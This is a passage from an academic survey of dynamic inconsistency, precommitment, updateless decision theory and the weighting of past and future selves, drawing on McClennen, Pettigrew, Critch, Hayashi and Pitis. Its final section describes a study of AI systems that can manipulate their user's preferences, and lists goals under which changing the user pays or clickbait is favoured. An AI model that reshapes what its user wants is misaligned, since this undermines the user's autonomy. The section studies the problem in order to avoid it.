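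Refusing a commitment doesn't show consistency either. A naive person sees no need for one, and a person who knows their weakness may have good reason to keep their options open. Suppose a gym visit brings a later benefit worth $8, and its cost on the day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. A member who values later benefits at 0.8 of immediate ones knows that she will go only if the cost is below $6.40. If she remains free to choose, she can expect to gain $3.07. A contract that forced her to go would add worthwhile visits on days when the cost was between $6.40 and $8, but it would also make her go when the cost was above $8. Her expected gain would fall to $3.00, so she is right to refuse the contract even though she knows she is inconsistent.

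Carrera and colleagues found that telling members about their past attendance, and about the tendency to overestimate it, made them less likely to take the contracts to go more. If demand for commitment rose with self-knowledge, the information should have had the opposite effect. A better test compares how often people want to go, how often they expect to go and how often they actually go. To measure how often members wanted to go, the researchers asked what they would pay for a bonus on each visit. A member who expects to make 8 visits should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would pay more, she also values the incentive to go more often. On average, members valued this incentive at between $1.78 and $3.00 per extra visit, but those who valued it more were no more likely to take the contracts.

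### Paying to overrule a later self

The main objection to this kind of planning is that the agent may use its resources to prevent choices it will later think right. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes such binding as a tax on one's future self, and suggests that it resembles conflict more than cooperation. A lock that makes the hyperbolic agent wait for the 110 imposes a loss on the self that wants the 100, even though that self has the same information and reasons just as well. The earlier self also can't appeal to a neutral standard. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the extra weight on the present as an error when they add up true costs, but the self that gives it that weight needn't agree.

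One reply is that an agent can plan around its later preferences without binding its later self, as the hyperbolic agent does when it budgets for 100. An agent that also binds its later self is only acting on the preferences it has, as any agent does. If the later self breaks the plan, it frustrates the earlier self in turn.

Another reply is that people often don't seem to mind being bound by their earlier choices. After a year, 110 of the date-locked savings accounts in the Philippines had reached their dates, and the owners of 109 of them chose to roll their savings over instead of withdrawing them. This suggests that their later selves didn't resent the lock, but the evidence is weakened because many of the accounts held so little that their owners had hardly any reason to withdraw.

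These replies are most convincing when the disagreement is brief. On Wednesday, the person with the report wants to write it on Thursday, and on Sunday, if they weigh all three days equally, they will wish they had. Only the selves that face the work disagree, so binding them serves what the person wants before and after the work. Alice's agent, by contrast, never goes back to its earlier ranking once Bob is born, so a lock it buys before the birth will keep overriding its new ranking for as long as it has choices to make about Bob.

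## The view that the agent should choose one policy and keep to it

A sophisticated agent often loses something by guarding against its own later choices. It buys locks, leaves its money with third parties, or gives up something it wants because it doesn't trust itself to stop in time. Some philosophers and decision theorists think a rational agent could avoid these losses by choosing a policy at the outset and then following it, with nothing forcing it to do so.

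### Keeping a plan without a lock

A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them, while a resolute chooser makes a plan and then keeps to it. McClennen (1993) argues in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that agents who can be resolute do better by their own standards.

Adrian Piper illustrates an argument in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* with the example of Irene, who wants to diet but knows that she will later want to stop. Irene could ask her dentist to wire her jaw shut.

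| What happens | Value to Irene when she plans | Value to Irene when the time comes |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the diet | 5 | 3 |
| The dentist wires her jaw | 4 | 1 |
| She abandons the diet | 1 | 5 |

If Irene is naive, she plans to diet and then abandons it, which is the outcome she ranked worst when she made the plan. If she is sophisticated, she has the dentist wire her jaw. If she is resolute, she diets without the wiring, which has the higher utility at both times (5 to 4 and 3 to 1). McClennen adds that precommitment reduces freedom and flexibility as well as costing money. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, but he also couldn't have responded to a mutiny.

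An agent that is resolute in McClennen's sense may still drop its plan if it learns something new about the outcomes. The case for keeping to a plan is also weaker if the agent doubts its own ability to choose rationally.

The comparison also depends on whether a dentist would wire Irene's jaw. If nobody would, a sophisticated Irene would expect to abandon the diet, and resoluteness would raise the outcome from 1 to 5 for the earlier Irene but lower it from 5 to 3 for the later one. The same is true of the agent that counts only living people. If it would otherwise buy an unbreakable lock for 0.9, both its earlier and later selves gain when it keeps to u and x without the lock, because the path is then worth 2 to each of them instead of 1.1. If no lock is for sale, the later self would rather have u and y. So McClennen's claim that resolute agents do better at every stage holds only when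 both selves like the alternative less.

### Why the later self should go along

Suppose Irene is now hungry and the dentist is no longer an issue. She can eat, which is worth 5 to her, or diet, which is worth 3. Most decision theorists would expect her to eat, because they accept a principle McClennen calls separability. Under this principle, an agent at any point in a decision tree should choose as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history.

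Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, discusses separability together with two other conditions that McClennen formulated: an acceptable plan should stay acceptable while the agent carries it out, and an agent should aim for the same outcome whether it reaches it by one choice or several. When preferences are unstable, no way of choosing meets all three conditions. Naive agents break their plans, sophisticated agents settle for a different outcome when they choose in stages, and resolute agents violate separability.

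Piper suggests that Irene will keep to the diet out of gratitude and relief, since she knows that her earlier self might have had her jaw wired. These feelings might well help, but if they made her prefer the diet, the table should already show her valuing it more than eating when the time comes, and it doesn't.

Defenders of separability also argue that only an agent's present preferences can move it to act, because a past preference can't directly cause a present action. McClennen answers that the agent may now prefer to do what it earlier intended. He doesn't want to assume such a preference just to rescue his theory, so he offers a reason to act as if one had it. Only her habit of deciding afresh at each point keeps a sophisticated chooser from the better outcome, so she has a reason to change that habit. McClennen points out that theorists already accept this kind of argument when they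 tell naive choosers to become sophisticated because sophisticated choosers do better.

The two changes differ somewhat, however, because a resolute chooser has to act against the preference she has at the time. A naive chooser who becomes sophisticated corrects a false belief about what she will do, but still never acts against her current preference. David Velleman, whose argument Verbeek reports, also doubts that success can settle which way of choosing is rational. He argues that picking a way of choosing because it succeeds is already a rational choice, which we cannot defend until we know what makes choices rational.

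*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) raises the difficulty using the example of someone who watches television in her coffee break. Beforehand, she prefers one episode to none and none to two. After the first episode, she prefers two to one and one to none. Later she returns to her original ranking. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would go on to a second episode, so she watches nothing, although she prefers one episode to none at every moment. Resoluteness is better for her than sophistication at every stage, and unlike in Irene's case, this doesn't depend on a dentist.

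Even so, when the first episode ends, she ranks watching two episodes highest. David Gauthier proposed judging ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and calling an act rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it. But the tempted viewer will rank ways of deliberating by her new preferences too. She may want to resist such temptations in future and still prefer a way of deliberating that makes an exception for today.

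McClennen's approach treats the viewer's earlier and later selves as partners who both gain from cooperating. The paper responds by comparing them to two farmers. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything, like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested half his field and expects help in return. If they are the same agent, she has changed her mind about what she wants from the deal. Likewise, a farmer who promised to help his neighbour has no reason to insist on helping once the neighbour decides to harvest alone.

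The paper concludes that resoluteness is usually either unjustified or unnecessary. If the viewer's real desires have changed, the argument for resisting fails. If she has wanted one episode all along and the temptation only confused her, she should stop after one because that is what she wants, whether or not she had planned to. The exception is when her deeper desires support either ranking equally well. She then has a reason to settle on one ranking, since switching could leave her with no television at all, which is worse than one episode on both rankings.

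Michael Bratman gives plans more limited authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks there is some rational pressure to keep to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that an agent should usually avoid changes it will regret when the plan is complete. This supports stopping after one episode, because the viewer will later wish she had. It doesn't support holding the agent to the plan that favours Alice, since that agent never goes back to its earlier ranking. More recently, Bratman has suggested that the agent may be under rational pressure to change her present preferences instead of acting against them.

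### A policy for every observation

Keeping to a policy can benefit an agent even when its wants never change. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you had the intention, you get the money in the morning, whether or not you then drink. By the afternoon, drinking would only make you ill, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you expect not to do. McClennen and Gauthier hold that a rational agent who was right to adopt the plan to drink will carry it out. Others think this conclusion shows that something is wrong with their theories.

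Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented, takes the idea further. LessWrong describes it as choosing the best map from observations to actions, as judged from the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it had before it observed anything. If π is a policy, the agent chooses the π with the highest

E_prior[U | the agent follows π],

and then does whatever π prescribes for the observation it has made. It still uses what it observes to decide which part of the policy applies, but doesn't use it to score the policy again.

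*Counterfactual Mugging*, a forum post by Vladimir Nesov, gives the best-known test of this view. Omega, who predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin and tells you that it landed tails. It then asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

| Policy | On heads | On tails | Expected value before the toss |
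|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 10,000 | −100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

You would commit to paying before the toss, but once the coin lands tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. The updateless agent pays anyway because it still scores the policy at 4,950. People's intuitions vary with how the problem is described. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers, while Nesov notes that the maxim "rationalists should win" could be read as a reason to refuse.

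A variant from the forum removes the bad luck. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays always ends up with $9,900. An agent that ignores what didn't happen sees no benefit in paying, so it refuses on both results and gets nothing. Someone in the discussion asked why an agent couldn't have values that give no weight to its selves in possibilities that didn't come about. It could, but it would always do worse in this game than an agent that pays.

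Other games reward refusal, such as one the forum also describes, in which No-mega gives you $10,000 if you would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Before you open it, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so you should choose to pay only if p is below about 0.33. If Omega comes out and asks for $100, an updateless agent still decides using its original value of p, although it can now see that No-mega isn't there. If it initially overestimated the chance of meeting No-mega, it will keep acting on that estimate.

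In an early version of the theory, the agent scored each action separately, so it could not coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless the agent would have made the same choice on the other result. If the agent expects that it would have taken $10 on the other result, it takes $10 on this one too. An agent that compares whole policies sees that taking $20 on both results pays $20, taking $10 on both pays $10, and choosing differently on each pays nothing.

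### Whose utility function scores the policy

In the counterfactual mugging, what you want doesn't change, since you prefer more money both before and after the toss. It also isn't dynamic inconsistency in the strict sense, because even before the toss you can see that if the coin lands tails and Omega asks, paying will leave you $100 worse off. You want to commit to paying because the commitment also affects what Omega does if the coin lands heads. LessWrong uses "dynamic inconsistency" more broadly, to include any case in which an agent would commit beforehand to a choice it wouldn't make at the time.

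Updateless decision theory addresses how new information changes a plan. Whether it helps when the utility function changes depends on which function replaces U in the formula, and the theory doesn't specify one. An agent that counts only living people reverses its ranking when Bob is born. It knew in advance that he would be born, so ignoring observations can't settle which ranking it should use.

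The hyperbolic agent has the same difficulty. Suppose it will be able to choose between 100 on day 30 and 105 on day 31. If it chooses its policy on day 0, it values the payments at 100/7 = 14.3 and 105/7.2 = 14.6, so it decides to wait. If it chooses on day 20, it values them at 100/3 = 33.3 and 105/3.2 = 32.8, so it decides to take the 100. Keeping to either policy would make the agent consistent, so the requirement to keep to one policy doesn't settle which day it should choose on.

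One could use the earliest moment. That makes some sense for beliefs, because the prior is what the agent believed before it had any evidence. For a utility function, the earliest moment may just be the date someone switched the agent on, in which case the view fixes the function at an arbitrary date. McClennen avoids choosing a date by rejecting a plan only if another is better at one stage and no worse at any other. This may settle little in a case like Irene's without her dentist. Keeping to the diet and abandoning it both pass his test, because each is better than the other at one of the two times.

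Selfish agents make the problem harder, because the function in the formula has to rank whole histories without marking which person is "me". In the two-room example, a policy that gives both copies equal weight requires the copy in Room 1 to pay, but a selfish copy that knows which room it is in has no reason to follow that policy.

Wei Dai discussed a more dramatic case on the forum. You must take either the left box or the right box, and the right one costs $100. A predictor has simulated you seeing a bomb in the left box, and has put a real bomb there if the simulation took the right box. Before looking, you would like to commit to taking the left box, because the predictor would then almost certainly leave it empty. But when you look, you see a bomb. If you are the simulation, your choice makes no difference to you, and if you are the real person, the left box will burn you, so a selfish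 person would take the right box.

Someone suggested that you could adopt updateless decision theory at that point, with a utility function that counts only those copies of you who have seen the bomb. Wei Dai agreed that this was coherent, but said that it would replace your indexical selfishness with another kind of selfishness, which you might find alien and want to think about for a long time before accepting. In the meantime, the theory wouldn't fit the values you have. He also doubted that a human could make such a commitment binding without technology for self-modification.

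Even an unselfish agent might change in this way. Wei Dai finds it puzzling that an agent that cares only about the one real world would want to overrule a later self that knows more about which world is real. The conflict would be easier to understand if the agent came to care only about the worlds it could still be in, because its earlier and later selves would then want different things. The person he was arguing with thought that the agent's values didn't change, and that the later self had different incentives because it knew how things had turned out.

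### Agents that rewrite themselves too late

An agent that starts without an updateless policy might rewrite itself to have one. Decision theorists on the forum use "Son of X" for the agent that X would turn itself into if it could. Sensible agents may not all become updateless this way, because the result depends on what has happened by the time they rewrite themselves.

Suppose an agent expects to meet Omega and can rewrite itself at noon. A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it causes, while an evidential decision theorist judges it by what it would be evidence for. If Omega later asks for the $100, LessWrong's analysis implies the following choices.

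| Situation at noon | Son of the causal agent | Son of the evidential agent | Agent that was updateless from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega hasn't scanned the agent, and the agent doesn't know the result of the toss | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Omega has scanned the agent, but the agent doesn't know the result | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| The agent knows that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

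The causal agent sees no point in changing after the scan, because it can no longer affect the prediction. The evidential agent still treats a willingness to pay as good evidence about the scan, but once it knows that the coin landed tails, it can no longer get the $10,000. (According to LessWrong, an evidential agent need not treat its choice as evidence about the scan.) Each agent installs the policy that is best for the possibilities it still considers open. One participant said that the values an agent preserves give no weight to anything that was no longer in the future when it rewrote itself.

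In the same way, a selfish copy that rewrites itself after seeing "Room 1" leaves out the copy in Room 2.

Another participant asked why anyone should worry about Son of X, since if we trust X's decisions we should also trust its decision to replace itself. That is fair if X has the right view of which possibilities matter. But someone who thinks an agent should pay after tails can't rely on X to modify itself into one that does, because after tails X sees the payment as a waste of $100.

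Even an agent that is updateless from the start has a version of this problem. Omega could replace the coin with the question of whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. If the agent works out the digit while choosing its policy, it rules out one of the results before it has chosen. One proposal is to have an early version of the agent, with strictly limited computing power, choose the program that the later version will run. The later agent would then be the "son" of the limited one.

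Wei Dai had made a similar proposal in 2011, but warned that the early version may choose a terrible program if it has too little time to think. If it has too much time, it may learn facts that weaken its position when it bargains with other agents. Competing builders would then have an incentive to make their AIs commit sooner, with less thought, than would otherwise be best.

### Is dynamic inconsistency always a mistake?

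In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that in his own decision theory "dynamic inconsistency is Always Wrong". Part of his reason was that an inconsistent agent is unstable under reflection, meaning it would change itself if it could. Hanson's everyday example was that we would like to commit to punishing people who hurt us, but once they have done so, we would rather save the effort. Yudkowsky replied that an agent able to modify itself would stop preferring to save the effort.

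A taste for revenge can deter rivals, as Omohundro noted, and by updateless reasoning, it can be worth having even if one sometimes has to act on it. Suppose you lose 10 if someone steals from you and another 20 if you punish the thief. If thieves know that you will let them go, the chance of a theft is 90% and your expected loss is 9. If they know that you will punish them, the chance is 5% and your expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

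This gives you a reason to become someone who punishes, provided that thieves can tell. It doesn't show that you should punish a thief if you never became such a person. In the bomb case, someone who sees the bomb can say that she never made a commitment and that, given what she cares about, she should take the box on the right. Wei Dai wasn't sure how to answer her, short of showing that her selfish values were mistaken.

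Yudkowsky's argument from reflection also does not settle which stable agent one should become, since the agent that counts only living people would be stable whether it fixed its ranking before or after Bob's birth. Someone who cares only about the actual world may also doubt that rationality requires choices at different times to be consistent with each other. Wei Dai's opponent held this view. He thought the usual reason for acting as if one cared about possibilities that never happened is a norm of consistency over time, and he saw no independent support for that norm.

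Wei Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he knows of no specific theory he thinks is better. If he follows something like it in the future, he expects it will be because he still thinks it is right at that point, not because his earlier self committed him to it. He is more firmly opposed to building it into AIs, because if the theory is reflectively consistent, they would never decide to stop using it.

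## The view that preferences from all times should share in the decision

An agent could give some weight to what it wanted in the past, what it wants now and what it will want later, and choose the option with the highest total. An agent that fixes its utility function, plans around its later preferences or keeps to one policy instead decides by a single ranking.

### Adding up one person's selves

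Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a proposal of this kind for people. In one example, Erik can pay his pension scheme an extra £50 this month for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so it seems odd to decide by his present tastes alone. In another, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to send 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like to sign, but he expects that in retirement he will want his children to have the money.

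Under the proposal, the value of an option is

the sum of w_t × U_t(option) over the person's selves,

where w_t is the weight of the self at time t and the weights add up to 1. Let A be the donation and B the gift to the children. Suppose Fernando now values A at 10 and B at 4, and will value them at 2 and 9 when he retires. At each date he gives 0.6 to the values he has then and 0.4 to those of his other self.

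| When Fernando decides | A (charity) | B (children) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 |
| After he retires | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0 |

Fernando signs the agreement now and will later want to undo it, although he will have learned nothing new. Weights that favour the present bring the inconsistency back, because the 0.6 weight moves from his younger self to his older self. If the younger Fernando always kept the 0.6, A would win at both dates. With equal weights, B would win at both, by 6.5 to 6.

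A slight bias towards the present does no harm in this example, because B wins at both dates as long as the present self's share is between a half and 7/13, or about 0.54. Sharing also means that a trader selling Fernando a lock and then a key would have much less to gain. If Fernando counted only his current values, signing would be worth 6 to him now and cancelling 7 later. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, those figures fall to 0.8 and 1.8.

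But Derek Parfit thought that a person may reasonably care less about a later self who is less closely connected to them, and Pettigrew discusses this defence of discounting at length. Someone who accepts this defence can't simply switch to equal weights to avoid the reversal.

The sum also requires comparing one self's utilities with another's. If we double the retired Fernando's utilities to 4 and 18, his preferences stay the same, but B now wins the first decision by 9.6 to 7.6. Pettigrew considers addressing this with the Zero-One Rule, which scales each self's utilities so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. But when there are only two options and two selves who disagree, the self with more weight then always gets its way, however little it cares about the choice.

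It may also be unclear which selves to count. Pettigrew's Aneri must choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so the conservation job suits her better. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation would now. Suppose conservation is worth 7 to her on her present values and will still be worth 7 if she takes that job. Police work is worth 3 on her present values and 8 on those she would acquire by doing it. If she scores each job by a weighted average of its value to her present self and to the self who would do it, police work scores higher only when the later self has more than 0.8 of the weight.

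At that weight, Aneri would join the police mainly because it would make her easier to satisfy. The first preference utilitarian function, U, gave an AI the same kind of reason to create undemanding people. A lower weight on later selves reduces this incentive but also gives Fernando's retired self less of a say.

Past selves raise a different problem. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If her old self rates the band at 10 and physics at 2, and her present self rates them at 1 and 9, the band wins whenever the old self has more than half the weight. Weighting selves by how long they lasted could easily produce that result, unless Blandine also counted the decades she expects to spend as a physicist. Giving past selves no weight avoids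 the problem, but it means that a wish deserves no respect once the person stops having it.

### A bargain across Bob's birth

Weights are less controversial when they lead to an outcome that both selves prefer to the one they would get without weights. The forum participant who invented Alice and Bob gave a second set of numbers for which this happens. As before, the agent counts only living people, chooses u or v before Bob's birth, and chooses x or y after it. Alice gets 1 from u, 0 from v, 2 from x and 0 from y. Bob gets −1 from u, 2 from v, −2 from x and 1 from y.

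| Path | Alice | Bob | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, then x | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| u, then y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v, then x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| v, then y | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that can't bind itself takes u, because u is better for Alice, and then y, because by then y is better for the two of them together. This path is worth 1, both for Alice alone and for the two together, while v followed by x would have been worth 2 by either ranking. The participant compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither acted selfishly.

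Another participant at first thought that a robot of this kind, if asked before the birth to commit to v and x, would refuse because it doesn't care what it will want after Bob is born. Someone pointed out that the commitment gives Alice 2 instead of 1, so the robot should accept for her sake alone, and the participant agreed.

But an agent that can bind its later self without giving anything in return won't choose this compromise. It will take u and lock in x, which gives Alice 3, for a total of 0. If it takes v without a lock, the later agent will choose y, which gives Alice nothing, for a total of 3. Each side can therefore gain by breaking the bargain, so something has to hold both of them to it. A trustee might agree to lock in x only if the agent has already taken v. The earlier agent would accept, because it would get 2 with the trustee and 1 without.

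Shared weights can replace the trustee. Suppose the agent always gives equal weight to Alice's ranking and the joint ranking, which amounts to counting Bob at half weight both before and after his birth. The four paths are then worth 1.5, 1, 2 and 1.5, so the agent takes v and then x without a lock. It would do the same if it favoured its current ranking, as long as that ranking got less than two-thirds of the weight. At 0.7, the bargain fails because, after the birth, y is worth 0.7 and x only 0.6, so the agent will choose y. Foreseeing this, it takes u beforehand and again ends up on the path worth 1 under equal weights.

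This solves the problem only for an agent that already wants to share the decision with its preferences at other times. An agent that cares only about its current ranking would adopt equal weights if the alternative were u and y, but would lock in x instead if it could.

### Deals with people who might exist

Robin Hanson takes a similar approach to ethics, which he calls "dealism" because he looks for deals that get people more of what they want instead of first settling what they ought to want. According to *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, he tries to take account of everyone's preferences, including those of past and future people and of people who could exist but never will. Births and deaths wouldn't change whose preferences count, so an agent that used this approach wouldn't need Wei Dai's fixed-date function.

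Wei Dai thought Hanson hadn't worked out the details, and asked how such an agent should weight possible people. It can't give every logically possible utility function the same weight, because for any function that gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 4, there is another that gives A −10 and B −4. The two cancel, so every history gets a total of 0 and the agent has no reason to do anything.

One commenter replied that this makes the method powerless but not wrong. To break the tie, the agent could create the creatures that existing ones want to exist, and then satisfy the new creatures' preferences too. Existing creatures would then control who joins the sum, so this favours the present much as U′ does, though less directly. Any other way of breaking the tie also needs a reason to count some possible preferences more than their opposites, and counting everyone doesn't provide one.

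Another commenter suggested that an AI's designers should average over everyone they can easily trade with. Living people are the easiest to trade with, though the commenter thought there might be ways to trade with the dead and even with other possible worlds. Trade explains why anyone would agree to the weights, but it gives no weight to a person with nothing to offer. The later agent in the second Alice and Bob example has something to trade because it controls the choice between x and y, while a possible person who will exist only if the agent creates him has no such control.

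### When the people disagree about the facts

If the parties agree on their weights but disagree about what will happen, the agent shouldn't keep the weights fixed. Critch (2017) proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for a machine that serves several people. He looks for a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another.

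In his example, a robot will either give a whole cake to one of its two owners or split it between them. An owner gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The first owner is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the second is 90% sure that it will look green. They know that they disagree. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20 units. If it gives the whole cake to the first owner on red and to the second on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

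No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. If the first owner's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it favours the same owner whatever colour it sees. The robot has to change the weights when it sees the cake:

new weight of an owner ∝ old weight × the probability that owner gave to what the robot observed.

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The rule follows because the robot maximizes a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, and each owner calculates their expectation beforehand with their own probabilities. In that sum, a benefit on red is therefore multiplied by 0.9 if it goes to the first owner, but by only 0.1 if it goes to the second.

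Suppose two owners start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If it rains, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 3 to 1. If it stays dry, they become proportional to 0.05 and 0.35, or 1 to 7. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here the weights set how much each owner's preferences count in the robot's decisions. The owner who forecast the weather better therefore gets more of what they want, as well as more trust in their forecasts.

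In effect, the owners have made a bet. The owner who doubted that it would rain accepted less influence in the rain in return for seven times the other's influence in dry weather, which they thought more likely. If it rains, that owner will wish they had insisted on fixed weights, but only as any gambler regrets a losing bet. Their utility function hasn't changed. The robot isn't dynamically inconsistent either, since the shift to 3 to 1 was part of its policy from the start. If it went back to equal weights after seeing rain, it would be cancelling the bet once the result was known, and neither owner could have relied on it to honour the bet. The loser is in much the same position as someone who agreed to pay Omega and then saw the coin land tails.

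Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) also built a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and examined its behaviour in a simple environment. The result doesn't determine how to choose the original weights. As Critch notes, a policy that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to build a machine that followed it. He also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

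Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that such bargains waste value when the agent knows more than the people it serves. In the cake example, the bet produces a total of 30 whatever colour appears, while splitting the cake produces 40. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it knows that the bet gives each owner only 15 on average. Pitis concludes that it would be better to align the principals' probabilities first. Owners who couldn't be persuaded would still prefer the bet, so this objection depends on whether the agent should serve people according to their own beliefs or more accurate ones.

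One person's selves rarely make bets like this, because a later self usually has more evidence than the earlier one, rather than a different forecast from the same evidence. But Critch suggests that a person may contain several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values. If the person gave more weight to the outlook that predicted best, the change might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

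### Weights that remember the past

In Critch's rule, the weights record who predicted what. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, had already derived the same rule for groups with different beliefs. He also showed that if a group cares about equality, its weights must record what each person has already received.

He illustrates this with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Each starts the summer with 2 units of food. The ant eats 1 and saves 1, and the grasshopper eats both. In winter, the starving grasshopper asks for some of the ant's remaining unit. In an ancient version the ant keeps it all, while in Disney's version the ants take the grasshopper in.

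Suppose a judge splits the unit equally. Over the whole year, the ant gets 1.5 and the grasshopper gets 2.5. If the judge is dynamically consistent, it must have approved of this division in the summer, when it would have looked unfair to the ant. Giving the ant everything gives each a total of 2, but the judge can defend this as equal only by citing what they ate in summer.

Hayashi's formula makes this precise. Let utility equal the food eaten, leave out discounting, and let the judge maximize

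−e^(−ant's total) − e^(−grasshopper's total).

This function gives more value to an extra unit for whoever has less. Written in terms of the winter's food alone, it becomes

−e^(−1) × e^(−ant's winter food) − e^(−2) × e^(−grasshopper's winter food).

In winter, the ant's weight is therefore e (about 2.7) times the grasshopper's, and the ant gets the whole unit of food. A judge that forgot the summer would weight them equally and split the food.

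Consistency may also require an agent to remember what could have happened. Hayashi borrows an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than choose either child herself. Benjamin loses the toss, reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. If she always agreed to a second toss when he lost the first, his chance would be 3/4 from the start. She replies that he has had his chance. Her answer makes sense only if she still counts the result that didn't occur, as the agent that likes certainty would have to do to keep to its plan.

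A judge that adds up utilities, with no concern for equality, can ignore the past and keep its weights constant only if everyone discounts the future at the same rate. Otherwise, the judge must multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor at every step, so the weights depend on how much time has passed.

Pitis reached a similar conclusion for artificial agents with several objectives. In his example, an agent chooses each day between play, which gives a reward of 0.5, and work, which gives 0.3. It discounts future play by a factor of 0.5 a day and future work by a factor of 0.9, then adds the two totals.

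| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up following the plan it ranked last. Armstrong's person with two discount rates keeps choosing cake for the same reason.

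Pitis proved that if objectives can have different discount factors, no combined ranking that ignores history can meet four modest conditions. The ranking must maximize expected utility, stay consistent over time, depend on every objective, and rank two options equally whenever they are equally good by every objective.

The agent can stop putting off work by letting its weights change. After a day, it multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from that day on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent chooses to work. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history.

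The memory keeps the agent to its first plan, but it doesn't give its later selves a say. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to 1/357 of its starting value. Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period, and thinks that each generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' preferences. Giving every future generation some weight doesn't help much either. If there are infinitely many generations and the total weight has to stay finite, the weights must shrink, and the earliest generations end up with nearly all of the total. For example, if each generation has half the weight of the one before, the first ten share 99.9% of it.

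He therefore proposes giving up a little consistency through what he calls historical discounting. At each step, the agent sets

new weight = η × (the weight carried over from the past) + (1 − η) × (the weight the present self would choose),

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the first self decides everything, and with η = 0, each self decides afresh. Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to want play only once every ten days. With η = 1, it plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.200 to the first self. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 to the first self. With η = 0, it plays for five days before settling into the same ten-day pattern, and the first self's value falls to 2.635.

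In this example, a small sacrifice by the first self gives the later selves most of what they want. The sacrifice is small because the first self discounts the distant future heavily and so hardly minds losing control of it. An agent like Wei Dai's, which doesn't discount the future, would give up far more.

### Serving someone whose preferences the agent can change

All these rules assume that the agent can't choose whose preferences enter the sum. An AI assistant may be able to, because it can influence what its user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight goals that designers might give such a system. In the paper, a reward function is a rule that scores each step of what happens, and the user's can change between steps.

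| What the system maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's score for each moment, by their preferences at that moment | Changing the user can pay |
| The user's score for everything, by their final preferences | Gives even more reason to change the user |
| The user's score for everything, by their initial preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
| The score by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user develop better preferences |
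| The user's score for each moment, without altering how their preferences develop | Often leaves nothing to do |
| The user's score for the next step only | Can favour clickbait and makes the system less capable |
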